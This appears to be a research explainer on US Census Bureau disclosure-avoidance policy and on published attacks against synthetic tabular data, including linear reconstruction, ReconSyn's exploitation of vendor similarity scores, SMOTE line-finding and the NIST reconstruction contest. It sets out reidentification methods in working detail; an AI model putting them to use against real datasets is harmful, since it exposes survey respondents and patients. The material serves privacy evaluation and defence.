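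The Bureau's leaders explained how they interpret the order at a statisticians' conference on August 2. Jarosz, Lee and Dick report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that the leaders said synthetic data may still be used to test code and check results, but not as the final published product. The order does not cover working papers, conference talks or research in the Bureau's secure data centres. Brookings' *What's the noise?* lists the SIPP Synthetic Beta and its validation process among the exemptions.

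Officials also said that drawing random subsamples and rounding at random remain legal, because these leave the underlying records alone. But random rounding is close to adding noise, since it also changes published numbers by a random amount. Randomly rounding a count of 2 to a multiple of 5 means publishing 5 with probability 2/5 and 0 otherwise, which keeps the average at 2. Unlike differentially private noise, random rounding always leaves a true zero at zero, so a published 5 proves that at least one such person exists. Differential privacy allows an output to reveal someone with certainty only with a tiny probability δ.

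### Reasons and objections

The department says its aim is accuracy. The Census Bureau mentions concerns that noise had made its statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. At the conference, its officials added that noise changes figures in ways that are hard to explain to users, and that the White House budget office had raised the matter repeatedly. They described the balance between detail, accuracy and confidentiality as a policy question and said the department had now put accuracy first. Jarosz and colleagues, who belong to organizations of data users, report that the panel offered anecdotes but no systematic evidence for these claims.

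The change also followed a lawsuit over the 2020 privacy system. America First Legal, a group co-founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, had sued to try to force the release of new census figures. Judges ruled that the suit came too late, and the group refiled it in February, 404 Media reported.

The law on confidentiality did not change. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, told the conference that the Bureau still interprets it as forbidding the publication of information that would allow reidentification, including through reconstruction. The Bureau thus acknowledges the danger that its own researchers demonstrated, but loses the two main tools it has used to reduce that danger. Officials said they would judge case by case how much risk is acceptable.

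Most objections follow from that combination. The Association of Public Data Users, in APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), argues that the country will get less privacy, less usable data, or both. It adds that even some critics of the 2020 system oppose the order. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, makes the similar point that removing a tool leaves the underlying trade-off where it was. (Damien Desfontaines is the privacy blogger Ted.)

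The association also disputes that coarse data are more accurate, and arithmetic supports its position in one important case. Suppose a new electoral district consists of 1,000 blocks with two Asian residents each. If the Bureau rounds every count to the nearest five, it publishes zero for every block, and the district's total is also zero. If it instead adds noise with a standard deviation of three to each block's count, the district's total will typically be off by about 95 out of 2,000. The Bureau can't avoid the problem by publishing a rounded total for the district, because nobody has drawn the district when the data come out. Random rounding would avoid the bias, and the total would typically be off by about 77.

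Rounding also protects less than it seems to. A count rounded to the nearest five is off by at most two. In Dinur and Nissim's setting, an attacker with enough varied counts of that accuracy would be wrong about at most 1,024 people, however large the table. Census tables contain fewer and less varied counts than the theorem requires, so it does not predict how well rounding would protect them, but it does suggest that the Bureau would need to drop many tables or merge many blocks as well as round the numbers it now publishes.

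Others object to how the department made the decision. Speakers at the conference accepted that putting accuracy first is a policy choice but said the agency's experts should choose the methods. The order took effect without public comment or the usual expert review. Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked what technical evidence supported it, according to Brookings.

### Effects on the survey and the 2030 Census

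The order affected the American Community Survey first. The survey has never used differential privacy, but it has relied on swapping and some synthetic values. On August 4 the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it could not say when the 2025 figures would appear, because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. In the three previous years it had published each year's figures in the first half of September. More than 100 businesses, nonprofits and academic groups then asked the Commerce Secretary to postpone the order, as The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick Critical of Delay* (2026) reports.

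The figures came out on October 29. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables containing small counts with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that the Bureau had withheld more. This is a mild test because the tables cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a few tables, and individual residents stand out far less there than on a block.

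The five-year figures, which combine five years of answers to describe much smaller places, will be more revealing. On December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing them in January 2027. They will still mostly reflect the earlier methods, because four of the five years have already been processed that way and the order lets the Bureau reuse those files. The 2029 edition will be the first made entirely without noise. In mid-October the Census State Data Centers (2026), a network that distributes the Bureau's data, posted a schedule with no release date for the survey's individual records.

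OnTheMap may remain available for a while. Its data come from a programme that combines payroll records from the states, and agreements with 12 states require noise. The Bureau will continue the programme's products until it has renegotiated those agreements.

The Bureau had planned to use noise in 2030, and its officials said the order had disrupted its research for that census. They noted that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block figures for only some areas. Jarosz and colleagues infer that states should expect less detail in 2030.

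The order may also affect which questions are on the census. Jarosz and colleagues describe leaked planning documents that cite the order as a reason to drop race and ethnicity from the main census form. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns of the same outcome. Dropping the questions would protect people's answers, but the Voting Rights Act requires mapmakers to use those answers.

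The Bureau plans to publish a demonstration of its new methods in mid-2027 and to ask for comments before it decides on the 2030 design. Officials said the release will include a simulated version of the edited file. Outside researchers could then attack the proposed tables and check their results against the records behind them, which only Bureau staff and contractors could do for 2010.

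## The census method applied to synthetic records

Attacks on synthetic records are easier to check than the census attack because researchers can fit a generator to a table they already have, treat that table as private, and compare an attacker's guesses with the real records.

### Early attacks on unusual records

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, tested whether someone who sees only a synthetic file can tell whose records were used to make it. In their test, an attacker names a target. The data holder draws 999 other records, flips a coin, and adds either the target's record or another random person's. The holder then fits a generator to the 1,000 records and publishes 1,000 synthetic ones, and the attacker guesses whether the target's record was among the originals. The attacker's advantage is how often they say yes when the target is in, minus how often they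 say yes when the target is out. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and always being right gives 1.

This attacker knows the target's complete record, the training algorithm, and the sizes of both tables, and has a reference sample of 10,000 records from the same population. They use the sample to fit their own generators to tables with and without the target, then train a classifier to tell the resulting files apart by averages, the frequency of each value, or correlations between columns.

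Stadler and colleagues attacked ten people in each of two datasets, Texas hospital records and Adult, a table of demographic and income data. They picked five at random and five with rare or extreme values. The attacker's advantage was close to 0 for the random people. For four of the five outliers in the Texas data, the mean advantage was above 0.2 against all three generators when the attacker used simple averages. For one outlier it was above 0.995 against CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables, so the attacker could almost always tell whether that patient was in the training data.

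A data holder could not have predicted which outliers were at risk. The simplest generator in the study draws each column independently, yet an attacker who looked at correlations gained an advantage above 0.68 against one person in the Adult data. When the attacker looked at averages instead, the advantage against that generator did not exceed 0.36 for anyone.

Differentially private generators also failed at first. With ε at 0.1, the attacker's advantage should have been at most about 0.11, but it was above 0.9 for two of the Texas outliers. The software read each column's range and possible values directly from the private table, a step the privacy guarantee did not cover. A patient with an unusually high bill could therefore widen the range of bills in the synthetic file. When Stadler and colleagues supplied the ranges and possible values from another source, the advantage fell within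 the limit for most outliers.

They also tested attribute inference by training a classifier on the synthetic rows. When the missing attribute was race, having the target in the data helped the attacker little, even if the holder published the real table. As with race in the census, a correct guess was weak evidence of a leak. Their results left open whether synthetic records reveal anything about ordinary people that an attacker could not have guessed without them.

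### Turning synthetic rows into equations

Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023), in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, adapted Dinur and Nissim's method to synthetic records. Their attacker tries to learn a yes-or-no attribute from the synthetic file, the size of the private table, and the quasi-identifiers of everyone in it (here, every column except the secret one). The attacker doesn't know which generator the holder used and needs no reference sample.

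Knowing everyone's quasi-identifiers is a strong assumption. The researchers defend it by noting that agencies often publish several versions of one dataset. The Census Bureau, for example, also releases individual records from the income survey behind the SIPP Synthetic Beta. The census attacker did not need this assumption for sex and age band, because the block tables gave exact counts of both.

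Suppose the private table is the county health survey and the secret is diabetes. The attacker knows that 14 respondents are women aged 60 to 64. In a file of a million synthetic rows they find 1,500 women of that age, of whom 450, or 30 percent, have diabetes. Scaled to the training table, this suggests that 0.30 × 14 = 4.2 of the real women have it. If t is 1 for a person with diabetes and 0 for a person without, the attacker can write

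t₁ + t₂ + … + t₁₄ ≈ 4.2

They do the same for every other pair of known attributes, such as women on a certain block or 60-to-64-year-olds on that block. In the census attack, every equation had to hold exactly. Here the estimates contain errors, so there may be no list of answers that fits them all, and the attacker looks for the values that come closest:

minimize Σⱼ | ĉⱼ − Σ tᵢ over the people i in group j |, with every tᵢ between 0 and 1

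where ĉⱼ is the scaled estimate for group j. The attacker then rounds the target's value to 0 or 1. Annamalai and colleagues solved this with Gurobi, the software that the Census Bureau used, and a single attack took at most about 20 minutes.

The scaling step corrects for any excess or shortage of women aged 60 to 64 in the generator's output. The attacker already knows there are 14, so they need only the share with diabetes from the synthetic rows. Scaling raised accuracy by up to 11.2 percentage points over using the synthetic counts directly.

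Groups defined by two known attributes worked best. One known attribute gave only about 100 counts, too few to determine 1,000 secrets. Two gave about 5,000 and three gave more than 100,000, but the groups defined by three attributes were smaller and their estimates less accurate.

### Separating a leak from a good guess

To test the attack, the researchers drew 1,000 records and picked one at random from those whose quasi-identifiers were unique in the table. Before fitting the generator, they replaced that person's secret attribute with the result of a coin flip. Knowledge of the population can't help predict a coin flip, so an attacker who is right more than half the time must be getting information from that person's record. The researchers repeated the whole procedure, including fitting a new generator, 500 times for each setting.

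The control serves the same purpose as the leave-one-out baseline, but it doesn't quite measure the harm to a real person, because real answers are partly predictable and an attacker could combine an ordinary guess with whatever the generator leaks. The test also leaves out people who share all their known attributes with someone else.

One dataset held Californians' answers to the 2018 American Community Survey in 16 columns, and the secret attribute was sex. The other held San Francisco fire department calls in 10 columns, and the secret attribute was whether the responding unit provided advanced life support.

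The attack worked best against RAP, a generator that adjusts an artificial table until its counts match those of the training table. These are its results with different numbers of synthetic rows:

| Synthetic rows | Accuracy, survey data | Accuracy, fire department data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

The targets were not chosen for rare or extreme values, so synthetic records can expose ordinary people too. But RAP is close to a worst case because the researchers had set it to reproduce all three-column counts, the same counts the attack uses. It is also the generator most like the 2010 Census tables, which gave the attacker exact counts.

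The attack also worked against a Bayesian network, though less well. When the synthetic file grew from 1,000 rows to a million, the attack's accuracy rose by 14.6 points on the survey data and 11.0 points on the fire department data. Larger files have less sampling error, as the earlier calculation predicts, so a test on 1,000 rows understates the risk of publishing a million.

The attack did no better than guessing against CTGAN, however many rows the attacker had. But CTGAN's three-column counts on the survey data were also off by 66 percent on average with a million rows, compared with 4 percent for the Bayesian network and 1 percent for RAP. Without differential privacy, no combination of generator and file size kept both the best attack's accuracy below 60 percent and the average error below 20 percent. The closest was the Bayesian network with 1,000 survey rows, at 60.8 percent accuracy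 and 17 percent error. The researchers chose both limits and say there is no agreed threshold for a serious breach.

### How much the equations add

With a million synthetic rows from RAP, the equation-based attack was up to 9.6 points more accurate than two older attacks. One of these copies the secret value from the most similar synthetic row, and the other trains a classifier on the synthetic data. With 1,000 or 10,000 rows, an older attack was more accurate.

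Golob and colleagues later ran the equations in eight tests on yes-or-no attributes from three datasets, averaging over all their generators. The method was never the most accurate of the attacks they compared, and a random forest, a common type of classifier, beat it in six of the eight tests. The census method was 1.2 to 7.3 points more accurate for people in the training table than for outsiders. That gap is much smaller than RAP's 37 to 45 points above chance, but RAP was not among their generators and their files had far fewer than a million rows. They also found the method impractical for columns with many possible values, because each additional value adds computation.

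These results suggest that the equations matter most when a generator reproduces counts very precisely and the attacker can draw many rows. Otherwise an ordinary classifier is about as good.

Later researchers have tried attacks that need less information about the training table. The attacker in *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) has only the synthetic file and the target's known attributes, and infers the missing one from the most similar synthetic rows. The auditor needs a separate sample from the same population to tell a leak from an ordinary guess. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (2025) assumes no side information. It clusters the synthetic rows to find where real records are likely to lie. It reports leaks of membership and sensitive attributes in health and financial data.

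### Adding differential privacy

Annamalai and colleagues repeated their experiments with differentially private versions of RAP and the Bayesian network. With ε at 10, the equation-based attack's accuracy against RAP on the survey data fell by 38.4 points to 49 percent, no better than a coin flip. Differential privacy at that ε allows accuracy of up to 99.995 percent, so the result doesn't rule out a more successful attack.

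This protection reduced accuracy. With a million rows, the average error of RAP's three-column counts on the survey data rose from 1 percent to 37 percent. At an ε of 100, the error was 15 percent, and RAP balanced accuracy and protection better than any of the ordinary generators, but only on the survey data. On the fire department data, the error was still 31 percent. The private Bayesian network was no better than the ordinary one at balancing accuracy and protection.

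The number of rows also stopped affecting the equation-based attack, because drawing more rows does not remove the noise in the fitted counts. It still affected the classifier attack on the private Bayesian network, which was up to 23.2 points less accurate at an ε of 100 when the holder released only 100 rows.

### Similarity scores as a way to query the private table

Many vendors check whether a synthetic file is suspiciously close to the real data instead of relying on differential privacy. The vendor sets aside half of the private table as a test set that the generator never sees, and the file passes if its rows are no closer to the training records than the test rows are. One test uses the share of rows that exactly match a training record, another uses the distance from each row to its closest training record, and a third uses the ratio of that distance to the distance to the second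 closest. If the file passes, the customer sees the scores.

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, looked at 12 vendors and found five that offered no differential privacy and based their privacy claims on similarity tests. They then built ReconSyn, an attack that uses the scores from these tests. The attacker can draw rows from one fitted generator, add or remove rows before submitting a file for scoring, and read the scores of files that pass. The attacker has no real records, no reference sample and no knowledge of how the generator works. Customers often have this kind of access, since vendors advertise unlimited rows and let them edit the output.

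The scores are useful to an attacker because the vendor computes them from the real table, without noise, for any file the attacker submits. Suppose the distance between two rows is the number of columns in which they differ, and the vendor reports the average distance to the closest training record. The attacker submits 100 copies of a common row they know is at distance 2, plus one row of their own. If the average is 1.98, the 101 distances add up to 200, so the attacker's row is identical to a real record. If the average is 2.01, they add up to 203, so the attacker's row differs from the closest real record in three columns.

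An attacker who already has a person's details needs only two submissions, one with that person's row and one without. If the share of exact matches changes, the person was in the training table. To learn Ruth's diagnosis, the attacker would submit her row with each possible diagnosis and see which one produces a match. In the researchers' tests this was always right and took seconds. The attack by Stadler and colleagues on the same kind of target took 2 to 121 hours, and its AUC was at most 0.65 against four of the five generators.

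### Rebuilding whole records

ReconSyn recovers complete records without starting from a target. It looks for outliers, who are often most at risk. The attacker draws a large sample, finds small, isolated clusters, and uses the scores to check whether generated rows in those regions match real records. They repeat this for 1,000 rounds, or 5,000 for the widest dataset.

The attacker then repairs the near misses. If a generated row matches Ruth's record in everything but the diagnosis, its distance is 1. Changing the block raises the distance to 2, so the block was right. Changing the diagnosis to another wrong one leaves the distance at 1, so the diagnosis is the column to fix. The attacker tries each diagnosis until the distance is 0.

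The next table shows the share of outliers recovered, as a range across five generators fitted without differential privacy. MNIST is a set of images of handwritten digits, treated here as a table with one column per pixel and one for the digit.

| Dataset | Columns | Outliers | Found by sampling | Found after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, reduced | 6 | 192 | 96–100% | – |
| Adult | 14 | 116 | 0–44% | 78–95% |
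| Census | 41 | 193 | 15–84% | 82–99% |
| MNIST | 65 | 488 | 0% | 80–99% |

The attacker knows which recovered rows are real, because a distance of 0 proves it. For MNIST, the researchers also counted images that were wrong in one pixel. Outliers were not especially easy to recover. When the researchers targeted any training record in the 14-column Adult data, using fewer rounds, they recovered 84 to 98 percent.

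Most of this leak comes from the scores. In a test with two columns, the attack recovered 95 percent of the outliers even though the generator had never seen the training records. An attacker who could score only one file recovered 8 to 17 percent of the outliers in the reduced Adult data, where only 13 to 32 percent of the guesses were right, and none in the other datasets. ReconSyn is therefore strong evidence against giving customers the scores, but it provides little information about what an attacker could learn from the rows alone.

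### Why a private generator was not enough

Fitting the generator with differential privacy did not stop ReconSyn. On the reduced Adult data, the attack recovered more than 95 percent of the outliers with each of four private generators, even at ε = 0.1. The privacy guarantee covers the generator but not the scores, and the attacker uses the generator mainly as a source of guesses. A generator that picked random values for every column also let the attacker recover all 192 outliers, partly because the six columns allow only about 100,000 different rows.

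Other defences would require vendors to give up something they sell. They could add noise to the scores, but each new file would use up more of the privacy budget, until the vendor had to stop producing data. They could limit the number of files, but customers often run the software on their own computers, where the vendor can't count the files. Hiding the scores would block this attack, but customers would have to trust the vendor's claim that the file had passed. Ganev and De Cristofaro think that even a pass-or-fail result alone could let an attacker find approximate matches.

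Some vendors also delete any synthetic row that is too close to a real one, which can make the leak worse. In the two-column test, once the researchers had drawn enough synthetic files, the deletions left visible holes around the outliers, which revealed those records. This attack does not work with many columns unless the attacker has particular records in mind.

The researchers gave two vendors 90 days' notice before publishing. One vendor stopped combining its filters with differentially private training, and the other began to offer differential privacy alongside its scores. Ganev worked for Hazy at the time, which also sells synthetic data, but anyone can repeat the experiments on public datasets.

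### Leaks that the scores miss

The scores are also poor at detecting leaks. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) found no clear relationship between a file's distance from the training records and its vulnerability to membership inference. In one experiment, CTGAN produced rows containing a value that only one person in the training table had. Those rows differed from that person's record in most other columns, so the distance test did not flag them.

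Similarity scores are still among the most widely used privacy measures for synthetic data in medicine, according to *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025). In 2026 Ganev and De Cristofaro reported that the European Commission had used such scores to assess synthetic records of cancer patients.

Ganev, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *SMOTE and Mirrors*, found a more extreme leak in SMOTE, a popular method for adding artificial cases of a rare class, such as patients with an uncommon disease. SMOTE picks a real record from the rare class and one of its nearest neighbours in that class, usually from the closest five, and creates a new record at a random point on the straight line between them.

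The attacker needs one synthetic file, the knowledge that it came from SMOTE, and two settings that they can estimate from the file. They don't need quasi-identifiers, a reference sample or scores. They look for lines that contain at least three synthetic rows. Real records lie at the ends of these lines, so a point where at least three of them meet must be a real record.

On eight datasets, every record the attack reconstructed was real, and on average it found 85 percent of the rare class. It found 43 percent of the rare class in the dataset where the common class outnumbered it by about 9 to 1, and all of it in the four datasets where the ratio was at least 26 to 1. SMOTE adds rows until the two classes are the same size, so a rarer class has more synthetic rows for each real record, which makes the lines between real records easier to find. An attack based on distance to the closest record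 succeeded only 16 percent of the time on the same data.

Ganev and colleagues expect their attack to fail on variants of SMOTE that place new rows anywhere in a region around real records, because those rows don't form lines. Membership inference would probably still work.

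## Comparing generators: which ones leak, and what the leak consists of

Most generators keep less of each real record than SMOTE does. The studies described so far don't show which generators leak most, because each used its own datasets, attackers and measure of success. Golob and colleagues ran one set of attacks against thirteen ways of releasing a table. They first tried their methods in a 2025 contest at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which they won.

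### The NIST exercise

The contest was part of a NIST programme called the Collaborative Research Cycle. NIST publishes benchmark tables, invites people to submit files made from them with any privacy method, and measures each file's quality and privacy. According to NIST's *Understanding Data Deidentification*, the purpose is to understand the methods better, not to rank them. From March to June 2025 the programme also invited outsiders to attack the files by reconstructing the attributes of particular people, partly to learn how suppression compares with differential privacy.

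The attackers worked on 10,000 records from the 1940 Census of Arizona, each with 25 columns. In one version of the task, they knew seven attributes of each person, including race, sex, mother tongue and veteran status, and had to guess the other 18, such as age, education and wages.

Simply counting correct guesses would reward an attacker for always naming the most common value. NIST therefore weighted each correct guess by the rarity of the true answer. If a table has n people and count(v) of them have the value v, a correct guess of v earns n/count(v). The score for a column is the weight earned as a percentage of the weight available:

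100 × (sum of n/count(v) over correct guesses) / (sum of n/count(v) over everyone)

Suppose eight of ten people do not have diabetes and two do. A correct guess earns 10/8 = 1.25 points for someone without diabetes and 10/2 = 5 points for someone with it, so 20 points are available. An attacker who guesses "no diabetes" for everyone is right about eight people and earns 10 points, a score of 50 percent. An attacker who is right about six of the eight and one of the two has seven correct guesses but earns 12.5 points, a score of 62.5 percent.

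The people who share a value have a combined weight of n, however many of them there are. The score is therefore the share of correct guesses for each value, averaged over the values. In the example it is the average of 75 percent and 50 percent. Always guessing the same value gives a score of 100 percent divided by the number of possible values, which is 50 percent for a yes-or-no column and 10 percent for a column with ten values. A score of 30 percent doesn't mean the attacker exposed 30 percent of the people, and scores from different tables are not comparable.

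A perfect attack in the contest would have earned 1,800 points for guessing 18 columns. The top entry from Golob and colleagues earned 1,078 points against a file protected by rank swapping, 415 against one protected by suppression, and between 338 and 363 against each of seven synthetic files. The next team's top entry earned between 242 and 248 against every file.

### Fourteen attacks on thirteen methods

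After the contest, Golob and colleagues extended the comparison to five datasets: two of census records, and one each on health, housing and small businesses. Their attacker sees one published file and knows a few attributes of the target, but has no real records, reference sample or access to the generator. Unlike the linear reconstruction attack, their attack doesn't require knowing everyone's quasi-identifiers.

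Two of the thirteen methods edit real records instead of generating synthetic ones. Cell suppression, as the researchers applied it, deletes a record if fewer than five people share its combination of key attributes, and publishes the remaining records unchanged. Rank swapping sorts the records by a numerical column and exchanges that column's values between nearby records, leaving the other columns unchanged. This differs from the Census Bureau's swapping of households.

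Five generators do not use differential privacy. Synthpop, a statistical package, creates the columns one at a time, each from those before it. TVAE is a variational autoencoder, CTGAN is the GAN from earlier attacks, and ARF uses random forests, which combine many decision trees. TabDDPM is a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove random noise that has been added to real rows. To make a synthetic row, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

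The other six are differentially private generators. MST, for example, counts how often values occur together in selected pairs of columns, adds noise to those counts, and draws rows from a model fitted to the noisy counts. AIM works in rounds, and in each round it tries to choose the counts that would improve its model most.

Most of the fourteen attacks are ordinary prediction programs trained on the published rows. The strongest on average, CoBP-RA, also uses relationships among the hidden columns. Suppose the county health survey includes medication, and the attacker wants to know both Ruth's medication and her diagnosis. A random forest first estimates a probability for every possible value of each hidden column. It might give a probability near 1 that she takes levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's, but similar probabilities for several diagnoses. The attack then finds the 100 synthetic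 rows most similar to Ruth in the known attributes and measures how much more often pairs of hidden values occur together in those rows than chance would predict. If levodopa and Parkinson's often occur together, the high probability of levodopa raises the probability of Parkinson's. A standard algorithm called belief propagation passes these corrections between related columns.

The next table gives scores for Adult, the demographic and income dataset, with 10,000 training records. The attacker knew age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status, and guessed the other nine columns. Always guessing the most common value scored about 10.

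| Release method | Plain random forest | CoBP-RA |
|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| TabDDPM | 38.9 | 40.4 |
| Synthpop | 28.8 | 30.7 |
| TVAE | 24.1 | 27.6 |
| Rank swapping | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| MST, ε = 10 | 24.1 | 25.7 |
| CTGAN | 21.2 | 24.9 |
| ARF | 20.5 | 23.8 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 22.1 | 23.5 |
| AIM, ε = 1 | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| MST, ε = 0.1 | 16.0 | 16.1 |

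Scores depended far more on the release method than on the attack. The random forest's score ranged from 16 to 52 across release methods, while for any one file the three best attacks scored within about three points of each other. Against cell suppression, the best attack was to copy the answers from the most similar published record, since the published records are real.

Combining attacks didn't help either. An attacker who knew which attack would be right about each record would gain 11.4 points over the best single attack, but none of the combinations Golob and colleagues tried could predict this from a target's known attributes. They allow that better attacks may still appear.

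Part of these scores reflects information the attacker already had, because one of the nine hidden columns is a numerical code for education, which the attacker knows in words. Against MST at an ε of 1,000, the attacks scored about 83 on that column, which accounts for about 9 points of the nine-column average of about 25. Another column, a survey weight with 8,477 distinct values, was almost impossible to guess and lowered the average.

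The methods ranked somewhat differently on other data. On the health dataset, with 1,000 records and a baseline of 42.5, the best attacks scored 83.5 against rank swapping and 75.7 against TabDDPM. The other generators, private or not, were much less exposed, with scores mostly below 50. On the business survey, which has 130 columns, rank swapping was again exposed, with a score of 80.8. TabDDPM scored no higher than the baseline there, mainly because it had failed to learn the table and produced poor data.

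A more accurate file usually exposes people more, but a data holder can sometimes reduce the exposure with little loss of accuracy. At an ε of 1, AIM scored 22.4 for reconstruction on the Adult data, barely half of TabDDPM's score. Yet a classifier trained on AIM's file to predict income did 98 percent as well on real records as one trained on real data. But on the housing data, where every column is a continuous number, models trained on the differentially private files at an ε of 1 or less predicted house prices no better than guessing the average price every time.

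The attacker's success also depended on which attributes they already knew, more than on how many. On the Adult data, raising the number of known attributes from three to six added 15.5 points to the random forest's score, and raising it to ten added only 2.7 more. A different set of six, which included occupation, type of employer and weekly working hours, gave the random forest a better score than the six demographic attributes. On the health data, demographic attributes were more useful. A data holder who tests a file against one assumed attacker can therefore misjudge the risk from another.

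### Where a larger privacy budget stops mattering

Golob and colleagues varied ε from 0.1 to 1,000 for the differentially private generators. Raising ε from 0.1 to 10 increased reconstruction scores on the Adult data by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the generator and on what the attacker knew. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 increased them by at most about 3.5 points, and for three of the generators the change was indistinguishable from zero.

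This is because MST measures only 14 of the 105 pairs of columns in the Adult data, just enough to link all 15 columns together. Without noise, it would reproduce the patterns in those 14 pairs almost exactly but still miss much of what the other 91 contain.

Scores kept rising slowly for AIM and for PrivateGSD, which evolves a synthetic table until it matches noisy counts. Almost all of this rise came from one simple attack that looks only at pairs of columns, which both generators reproduced more accurately as the budget grew.

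This ceiling was observed in particular generators and is not guaranteed by differential privacy. Golob and colleagues did not test neural networks or language models trained with differential privacy. The ceiling would not protect people in a system like the Census Bureau's TopDown algorithm, which counts every combination of the attributes it covers and, with a large enough privacy budget, would reproduce the confidential counts almost exactly.

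The ceiling does not apply to membership inference either. In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that, for both MST and PrivateGSD, attackers identified members of the training table more and more reliably as ε rose to 1,000. Golob and colleagues suggest that this is because membership is a single yes-or-no fact about each record, while reconstruction requires the synthetic file to preserve the relationships among many columns.

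### Memorization or population patterns

The memorization test runs the same attack on training records and on held-out records from the same population to approximate the leave-one-out baseline. The difference between the attack's scores on the two sets is the memorization gap.

The test used the Adult data with 1,000 training records. The attacker knew every column except income, which was recorded as above or below a threshold, so blind guessing scores 50. The scores are averages over three attacks and five separate samples of training records.

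| Release method | Training records | Held-out records | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | +20.0 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | +13.5 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | +13.1 |
| ARF | 65.9 | 63.6 | +2.3 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | +1.6 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | +1.0 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | +0.5 |
| AIM, ε = 1 | 57.0 | 56.6 | +0.4 |
| TVAE | 63.3 | 63.4 | −0.1 |

Only the first three gaps are statistically distinguishable from zero. For the other methods, nearly everything the attacker learned about people in the training data was also true of similar people outside it. Synthpop and TabDDPM show why the held-out column is necessary. Attackers did equally well against both generators on people outside the training data, but TabDDPM's gap was eight times as large.

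Population patterns therefore account for most successful guesses across the methods as a group, but for a smaller share against the three that memorize. Against TabDDPM, the attacks scored 36.4 points above blind guessing on the training records. Population patterns account for 22.9 of those points and memorization for the other 13.5, or more than a third. For cell suppression, memorization accounts for nearly half.

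The test could also miss small leaks. With only five samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for ARF's gap runs from −3.2 to +7.8 points. And because the gap is an average, a generator could memorize a few people without noticeably changing it.

A generator that memorizes a table of 1,000 records may memorize far less of a larger one. When the health dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 records, the random forest attack's score against TabDDPM fell from 75.1 to 47.7, close to the baseline of 42.2. Cell suppression leaked more, with the score rising from 58.6 to 87.1, because more combinations of attributes reach the minimum of five people in a larger table, and the method publishes those records unchanged.

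The researchers also tried an older risk measure that uses no machine learning. They looked for people with an uncommon combination of known attributes, and counted a success only when matching rows in the file showed the right sensitive value and that value was rare. TabDDPM had the highest risk by this measure, which suggests that some of its rows closely repeat real ones. But the measure wrongly rated rank swapping as safer than Synthpop and TVAE, since rank swapping leaks individual records and the other two show no sign of doing so.

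### Who carries the remaining risk

Golob and colleagues also scored each person separately, using the Adult data with 10,000 training records. Using only the known attributes, they marked as outliers the 10 percent of people who were easiest to separate from everyone else.

TabDDPM's file let the attacker reconstruct outliers 3.4 times as well as other people. American Indian and Alaska Native people, who were 1.1 percent of the table, had an average score seven times that of White people. Few synthetic rows share such a person's known attributes, so those that do are likely to reflect that person's own record. The 2010 Census tables also exposed people who were unlike their neighbours.

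With Synthpop, the ratio between outliers and others was 1.0, so the outliers in this table are not simply easier to guess. With MST, no racial group's average exceeded about 1.5 times the overall average, even at an ε of 1,000.

Cell suppression spread the risk differently because it deleted so many records from the smallest groups. American Indian and Alaska Native people scored only 4.1, compared with 29.8 for White people and 61.0 for Black people. Outliers as a whole were still reconstructed 2.3 times as well as other people, because many of them have combinations of attributes just common enough to escape deletion.

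Some of these groups are small. The 1.1 percent amounts to about 110 people, and the average for an even smaller group changed from 0.19 to 0.16 when the researchers repeated the scoring. The sevenfold difference is much too large to be chance variation of that kind, but smaller differences between groups could be.

### Do membership and reconstruction find the same people?

Most privacy tests of synthetic records measure membership inference. To compare it with reconstruction, Golob and colleagues turned their attack into a membership test. The attacker takes a complete candidate record, hides some of its columns, reconstructs them from the synthetic file, and treats an accurate reconstruction as a sign that the record was in the training table. They compared this test with a standard one that uses the distance from the candidate to the nearest synthetic row.

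Both tests identified the same methods as risky. On the Adult data, the distance test had an AUC of 0.77 against TabDDPM, and the reconstruction test had an AUC of 0.62. Against MST, both had an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

The two tests agreed much less about individual records. When the researchers ranked TabDDPM's 10,000 training records by each test, 3,269 were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Two unrelated rankings would disagree this way on about half the records, so the tests share some information but far from all.

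The records that only the distance test ranked highly had near copies in the file, and mostly belonged to people with ordinary known attributes and rare hidden ones. The records that only the reconstruction test ranked highly had no near copies, and belonged more often to women, racial minorities and people with unusual attributes. A data holder who runs only one test will miss many of the people the other would find.

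### Membership inference from the rows alone

Membership inference from a published file is usually hard. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* (Ward, 2026) compared attacks on 1,525 synthetic files from nine types of generator and 35 datasets. The best attack, Gen-LRA, uses the synthetic file and a reference sample from the same population. It estimates how probable the synthetic rows near the target record are, first from the reference sample alone and then with the target added. If adding the target makes those rows much more probable, the target was probably in the training table.

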